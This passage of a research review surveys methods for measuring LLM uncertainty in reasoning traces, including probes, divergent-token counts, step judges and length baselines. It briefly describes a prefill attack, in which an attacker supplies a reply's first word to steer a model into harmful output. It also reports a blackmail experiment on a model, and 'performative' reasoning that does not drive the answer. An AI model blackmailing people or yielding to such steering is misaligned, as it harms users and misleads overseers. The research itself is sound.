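They also trained simple probes to predict the outcome distribution at each token from the activations there, using ten maths questions. The average error, measured as a KL divergence, was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer with full certainty. When they fed the same text to a different model, Gemma 2B, and trained probes on its activations, the error was 0.19. So the text itself contains most of the information about where a response is heading, and Llama's own activations may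 add some more.

The test was easy because it held out individual token positions, and neighbouring positions usually have almost the same outcome distribution. A probe could therefore do well by recognising which part of a response it was in. The Gemma probes had the same advantage, so the gap between the two models is more informative than either error alone. A warning system would need probes that work on new questions, and ten questions are too few to show whether these probes would.

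### What forks mean for users and tests

Bigelow and colleagues criticise earlier uncertainty measures for looking only at final answers. The criticism is fair for the probability of the answer token and for confidence stated afterwards, but weaker for measures that sample complete responses, including semantic entropy. Each fresh response passes through its own forks, so the collected answers reflect the uncertainty at all of them. The 300 complete responses to the question about the actress recovered the outcome distribution at the first token because both estimate the same thing.

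Whole-response sampling doesn't show where in a response the answer was decided. Two models might both split 56–44 between the same two answers, one deciding at the first word and the other at the last, and their collected answers would look the same. A user who only wants to know how far to trust an answer doesn't need to know where it was decided, and sampling whole responses uses far fewer tokens. For a 150-token response, ten complete samples take 1,500 tokens, compared with about a million for Forking Paths Analysis.

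Knowing where an answer is decided could also let a chatbot tell the user that its answer depends on Mia Sara's date of birth, which takes a minute to look up. Users might not look it up, since the step-by-step scores in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment reduced checking. But those scores didn't come from resampling, and nobody seems to have tested a display that points to a fork.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that sudden changes within a response could make single-run evaluations misleading. On an ordinary benchmark, repeated runs already address this problem, and finding the fork would not make the average score more accurate. Finding it could still show developers why the model fails, for example that it recalls a wrong fact at the start and reasons correctly from there.

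The argument is stronger for safety tests, because users and attackers can steer a conversation toward replies that random sampling rarely produces. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with a certain word 1% of the time, and 90% of the replies that begin that way are harmful. If its other replies are all safe, ordinary testing will find a harmful reply in about 0.9% of attempts, but an attacker who can supply the first word of the reply will succeed 90% of the time. Forking Paths Analysis would not find this word, because it ignores alternatives with a probability below 5%.

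Bigelow and colleagues present these safety and evaluation consequences as possibilities that their experiments didn't test. They used reasoning problems and short stories, with no harmful requests and no users. Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiment comes closer. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other objections at influential points in the reasoning. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other responses changed the rate of blackmail only slightly. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some target meanings they eliminated the blackmail entirely. Someone who tests a model's safety with handwritten edits could therefore conclude that its decision is fixed, when a sentence the model might well have written would have changed it.

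## Measuring confidence in a given chain of reasoning

Resampling can show what else a model might have written, but a user with one response wants to know whether that response is right. For this reason, *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about a trace. Before the model starts reasoning, uncertainty about the question covers all the answers it might give, whereas uncertainty about a trace concerns the answer at the end of one particular chain of reasoning.

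Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has two ways of solving a certain kind of physics problem. On every such problem, it works carefully in 40% of its responses and gets 90% of those right. In the other 60% it takes a shortcut, gets 20% right, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Before the model starts, its chance of a right answer is

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48.$$

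The shortcut's wrong answer is just as common, at 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so neither agreement among repeated answers nor semantic entropy can distinguish the two answers. Knowing which method a response used is far more informative, as the scores for 1,000 responses show.

| Confidence attached to each response | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 for all | 0 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 for careful responses, 0.2 for shortcuts | 0 | 0.84 | 0.132 |

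The user needs the scores in the bottom row. An evaluator who wants to know how well the model does on such problems needs the 48%, which doesn't depend on the method used in one response. But an evaluator testing a filter that accepts or rejects single responses needs scores for single responses.

After a model writes out its reasoning, its probability for the final answer is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so this probability doesn't show how reliable the reasoning is. Recent methods therefore examine the reasoning itself for signs of error.

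### Counting the tokens on which two models disagree

Li and colleagues started from an older method that picks out the tokens most relevant to the answer and multiplies their probabilities. When they replaced each probability with the same constant, calibration generally improved. The product then depended only on how many tokens the method had picked, so they looked for a better set of tokens to count.

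They chose tokens on which two models disagree. A second, smaller model reads the finished response and computes its own next-token distribution at every position. If the two distributions are $P$ and $Q$, their disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2},$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.53. Any token above a threshold counts as divergent. The threshold was 0.50 for Qwen2.5 models, 0.60 for Qwen3 and 0.85 for Gemma 3, so this token would count only for Qwen2.5.

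With $m$ divergent tokens, the confidence is 0.95 − 0.09$m$, with a minimum of 0.05, reached at ten tokens. A second version raises the average token probability to the power $m + 4$. If the average is 0.95, this gives 0.81 with no divergent tokens and 0.49 with ten.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and four sets of maths problems. The table gives the averages. For reference, the last row gives results for a separate model trained to grade solution steps.

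| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Older method (product of selected tokens) | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Count of divergent tokens | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Count combined with average token probability | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Trained grader | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The large improvement in ECE depends on how the test sets were built. Responses were sampled so that half were right and half wrong, whatever the model's real accuracy. On such a set, a constant confidence of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero, and any score that is usually high will look badly overconfident. Gemma 3 27B's average token probability had an ECE of 0.445 on MATH-500, which implies an average confidence of about 0.945. The model actually solved 89% of those problems, so in ordinary use the gap would have been closer to 0.05. On the hardest competition problems, where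 most models were right less than 30% of the time, the same score would have been even more overconfident than the balanced sets suggest. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in this way, and on AUROC the plain count was barely better than stated confidence.

The method also works on closed models if the full text of their reasoning is available, because two small outside models can process that text. Li and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-V3.2, using two Qwen2.5 models and four sets of competition problems. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.40 and an AUROC of 0.84. The count alone had a better ECE (0.14) but a worse AUROC (0.67). Combining the two lowered the ECE to 0.07 and left the AUROC at 0.84, so adding the count to stated confidence improved its calibration but barely changed how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

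One advantage of the count is that it doesn't change the response. By contrast, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to state a confidence along with its answer lowered its accuracy from 57.5% to 51.5%.

### Checking the steps against the conclusion

A response can go wrong at a step that both models find perfectly natural. ChainUQ, a method from Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainUQ*, checks the content of the steps instead:

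1. The model answers a question, and the software splits the response into intermediate claims and a conclusion.
2. A small network reads the model's activations, with special attention to the conclusion, and gives a first confidence score.
3. A second language model judges whether each claim has support in the source text, fits the claims before it and helps to establish the conclusion.
4. A calibrator adjusts the first score using the share of claims that passed, along with other features such as token probabilities and the length of the reasoning.

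Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to answer the questions and Mistral Small 24B as the judge. They trained the small network on HotpotQA and tested it on both HotpotQA and three other sets of reasoning questions.

ChainUQ's reported average relative gain of 3.1% in AUROC matches a comparison with UHead, one of the four trained probes it was tested against. The average gain over the best competitor on each dataset is 1.8%, or about one point of AUROC. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four datasets, ChainUQ scored 0.625 and the best competitor 0.624.

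The other headline figure, a cut of up to 45% in ECE, comes from HotpotQA, where ECE was 0.011, compared with 0.020 for isotonic regression applied to the same first score. Isotonic regression is a standard way of rescaling scores without changing their order. The paper's ECE differs from the usual one because it treats a confidence of 0.2 as an 80% confident verdict that the answer is wrong, and measures how often such verdicts are correct. A reduction of 0.009 would make little difference to a user, but the Brier scores changed much more.

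| | ECE, rescaled only | ECE, with evidence from the steps | Brier, rescaled only | Brier, with evidence from the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.157 | 0.049 |
| MuSiQue | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| bAbI | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.197 | 0.148 |
| StrategyQA | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.111 | 0.109 |

The Brier score on HotpotQA fell by more than two-thirds, so the step judgments apparently separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the activations did. But on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and bAbI, the model that judged the steps also decided whether the final answers were right. If it misreads a passage, it may approve both a bad step and the wrong answer that follows, and the calibrator's score then improves for predicting the judge's mistake. The Brier score hardly changed on StrategyQA, where the answers are yes or no and need no judge. StrategyQA also differs from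 the other datasets in other ways, so this is only a hint that the shared judge inflated the improvement. Yu and colleagues checked the judge against two models with at least 70 billion parameters, which agreed with it on more than 91% of verdicts, but different language models can misread a passage in the same way.

The judge also has to process every response once the system is in use. Anyone who can run a model three times the size of the first model could use it to check whether the answer is right, and ChainUQ would have to outperform that check to be worth using.

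### Following doubt through the activations

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) finds directions for uncertainty in a model's hidden state without using a judge or graded examples. It starts from lists of words that express doubt or certainty, sorted into four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and a general kind. An existing technique, the J-lens, estimates how a change in the hidden state at one layer would affect the words the model produces later. Running it in reverse gives each word a direction in the hidden state. For each kind of uncertainty, the method then subtracts the average direction of the certainty words from that of the doubt words to get a single direction.

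When the model reaches the marker that ends its reasoning, the software measures how closely the hidden state aligns with the four directions. The result ranges from about 0.6, when the state points equally away from all four, to 2.6, when it points equally towards them. Multiplying this number by the average token entropy over the whole trace gives the uncertainty score, which is not a probability. Two traces with the same entropy can differ about fourfold in their scores. The alignment ignores how strongly the state points in any direction, so slight doubt can count as much as strong doubt.

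Braun and colleagues also read the four directions at every token. In Qwen3.5's answer to a question about Hamlet, the reading was mostly "missing information" while the model stated that Shakespeare never specifies which hand Hamlet used. It changed to "conflicting evidence" where the answer contrasted Hamlet's love for Ophelia with his cruelty. These labels are hard to check, and the same answer ended with "general uncertainty" on the word "her". Adding the directions to a model's activations gave better evidence, because it made the model hesitate even over simple questions. This shows that the directions affect what the model writes, but not that each one represents the kind of uncertainty it is named after.

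### Long traces are more often wrong

The simplest trace-level score is the number of tokens in the trace. Models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them, where they also make more mistakes. Braun and colleagues tested this score with three reasoning models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral) on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks covering science, maths and trivia. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.69, higher than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

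To find out what other measures add beyond response length, the researchers sorted each benchmark's responses into ten groups of similar length, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results.

| | All responses | Responses of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| TokUR (slightly altered copies of the model reread the trace) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.66 |
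| Average token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| U-Space score | 0.71 | 0.69 |

TokUR was the best of the existing methods before Braun and colleagues controlled for length. With that control, it fell below average token entropy, which takes almost no extra computation. The U-Space score kept nearly all of its advantage and came first for each of the three models, but its lead over token entropy is only about three points.

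Length matching is a strict test, perhaps too strict for a user's purposes. Length requires no extra computation and partly reflects how hard a problem is, so a measure that picks up difficulty through length still gives useful information. The matched figures help developers decide whether a more complicated measure is worth adding to a token count. Published results often don't show whether it is. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues included length among their baselines, although ChainUQ's calibrator uses it as an input.

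Li and colleagues checked whether response length explained the link between their count of divergent tokens and accuracy, since a longer response has more chances to contain a divergent token. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, accuracy fell from at least 97% with no divergent tokens to below 30% with eleven or more. When they divided the count by the length of the trace, accuracy still fell, but only to about 50% in the tenth of responses with the highest ratios. Length therefore seems to account for only part of the effect.

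A long trace doesn't always indicate a worse answer. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest quarter, and most of the other models also did slightly better with longer traces. Properly extracting a network of causes from a document may take more writing.

Researchers also disagree about where the length signal comes from. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites work by Devic and colleagues that attributes the signal to reasoning training, because length had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 in reasoning models and at most 0.60 in base models. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off and found no difference in the length signal on open-ended maths. The paper's best result, an AUROC of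 0.965, came from a model with no reasoning training. Althoubi thinks the answer format, multiple-choice or open, explains the conflict. A length threshold that works for one kind of test may therefore fail on another.

### When valid solutions differ

Some methods compare several traces for the same question, so they measure uncertainty about the question rather than confidence in one trace, though they use more than the final answers. In *GRAPHEVAL* (2026), Revalor, Quer and colleagues have one model write several chains of reasoning and a second model break each chain into simple facts, with links showing which facts depend on which. The more the resulting graphs differ, the higher the uncertainty. If the average distance between them is $D$, the uncertainty is $1 - 1/(1+D)$, so a distance of 0.1 gives 0.09 and a distance of 0.5 gives 0.33. This score is meant to detect unsound reasoning,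 including reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. It rose as the reasoning became less sound in 88.9% of the settings that Revalor and colleagues tested.

Comparing graphs can mislead when a problem has several good solutions. If three of five responses use algebra and two use geometry, their graphs will differ even if all five are correct. GraphEval reduces this problem by also comparing the conclusions, so responses that reach the same answer by different methods are rated as more similar, but it still counts the difference between the methods.

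In *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled five solutions to each question and had the same model choose the better of two at a time, over several rounds with different pairs. On reasoning tasks, the model was more often right when no solution stood out within a round, and more often wrong when its favourite changed from round to round. They suggest that when no solution stood out, several plausible ones were competing. The model may also have little reason to prefer one solution when a problem is easy and all five are correct. Under either explanation, a measure that treats the lack of a clear favourite as doubt would warn users about questions the model is more likely to get right.

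Adding the instability between rounds to the spread of final answers raised AUROC on MATH-500 from 0.82 to 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.76 to 0.78 for DeepSeek-R1. On HotpotQA, where the questions mostly require finding facts, the comparisons carried little information, and for the strongest models the spread of answers worked better alone. The target was also easy to predict from the spread of answers, because a question counted as unreliable if any of its five answers was wrong, and when answers to a question with one right answer disagree, at least one must be wrong.

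Divergent tokens have a similar problem. A small model may assign a low probability to a step because the larger model made a mistake or used a method that the small model would never have produced. Li and colleagues found that larger second models usually ranked answers better, which fits the idea that some of these low probabilities reflect the small model's limited ability rather than errors in the reasoning.

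### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Methods that score reasoning steps assume that the steps are related to the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped each response at many points and tried to predict its final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, made the model answer immediately, and used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which answer, if any, the reasoning text had reached.

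On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before Gemini could find an answer in the text. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in one option was at least 90% throughout. In one of these, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

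On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from the activations at about the same rate as it became visible in the text. GPT-OSS showed a clearer gap between the two, though a smaller one than on MMLU. The written reasoning therefore seems to matter more when the model can't answer from memory. A judge that checks the steps of an MMLU response may be grading an explanation that had little influence on the answer.

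A model's answer can change during its reasoning. When asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, DeepSeek-R1 first leaned towards the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in the reasoning, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. A system that stopped the response at 90% confidence would have shown the wrong answer.

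Visible reconsideration in a reasoning trace is a modest sign of real uncertainty. Gemini identified 4.5 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per 100 steps in ordinary MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, and 2.0 in responses where the probe was confident throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when the text changed direction and when the probe did. A user who sees "wait" in a trace has some reason to be less sure of the answer, but can't assume that the model was confident until then.

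*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) plots average token-level entropy over the course of Qwen 2.5's answers to school maths problems. Entropy falls in both right and wrong answers, and the two curves separate only in some stretches. However, the shape of the whole profile was a strong predictor of whether the answer was right.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Tests of recent models conflict on whether reasoning improves calibration. Results were mixed for GPT-5 on ConfidenceBench and for the small models that Ou and colleagues tested. Althoubi cites two other groups with less favourable results. Fu and colleagues found that reasoning raised confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones, and Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply.

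Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't settle this, because they differ in training as well. Althoubi's switch avoids the problem, since Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning from identical parameters. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem on five benchmarks, using versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. If a problem has $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ are the particular answer $a$, this is

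$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

With four wrong answers, three of them the same, $C$ is 0.5. Reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500 and from 0.59 to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro. The rise was about as large when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, so the removal of easier problems doesn't fully explain it.

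Asking a model the same question several times is a less reliable way to catch errors when the model reasons, because its wrong answers agree with one another more often. But it also makes fewer mistakes, so users are better off overall. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right averaged 37% without reasoning and 14% with it.

Reasoning can reverse how a score relates to correctness. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer tokens predicted a right answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on. If a developer set a filter on this score in one mode and then switched to the other, the filter would keep the worse answers.

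Althoubi also tried choosing among a model's eight answers by weighting the vote by confidence scores. Across seven methods, eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weights changed the outcome in only 1.5% of cases, so a score can have a respectable AUROC and still almost never affect which answer is chosen. When the weights did change the outcome, the weighted choice was right 56% of the time.

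### Probes on intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, reconsider it and try again, so a trace may contain several answers before the last. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether each of these answers was correct. Boppana and colleagues' probes instead predict what the model will answer, whether or not it is correct.

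The researchers tested six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They cut each reasoning trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and grade the answer in each piece. The probe's input was the last layer's activations at the end of each piece. In many cases a weighted sum of these activations was enough.

Calibration was good on the kind of problem used for training, with an ECE of 0.01 to 0.07 on GSM8K and on MATH for all but one model. It was less good on the harder AIME competition, where ECE was 0.08 to 0.14. The table shows how the 8-billion-parameter Llama version's probes performed when tested on other problems. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

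| Training problems | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The two easier sets of maths problems were nearly interchangeable as training data for the probes. On AIME, every probe trained on another dataset was badly calibrated, including the one trained on logic puzzles, which ranked the answers best.

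Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on an ordinary Llama model of the same size. This probe did much worse, and they suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens a model's ability to check itself. But the ordinary model wrote only one answer per problem, so its probe probably had fewer training examples.

These probes mainly add a score that updates while the model is still working. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to stop a model once it reached an answer the probe rated highly, which cut token use by 24% without lowering accuracy. Boppana and colleagues' probes cut it by 68% on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. Both results suggest that models often keep reasoning after they have an answer good enough to give. For a new kind of problem, a developer would first have to grade some answers and choose the stopping threshold again.
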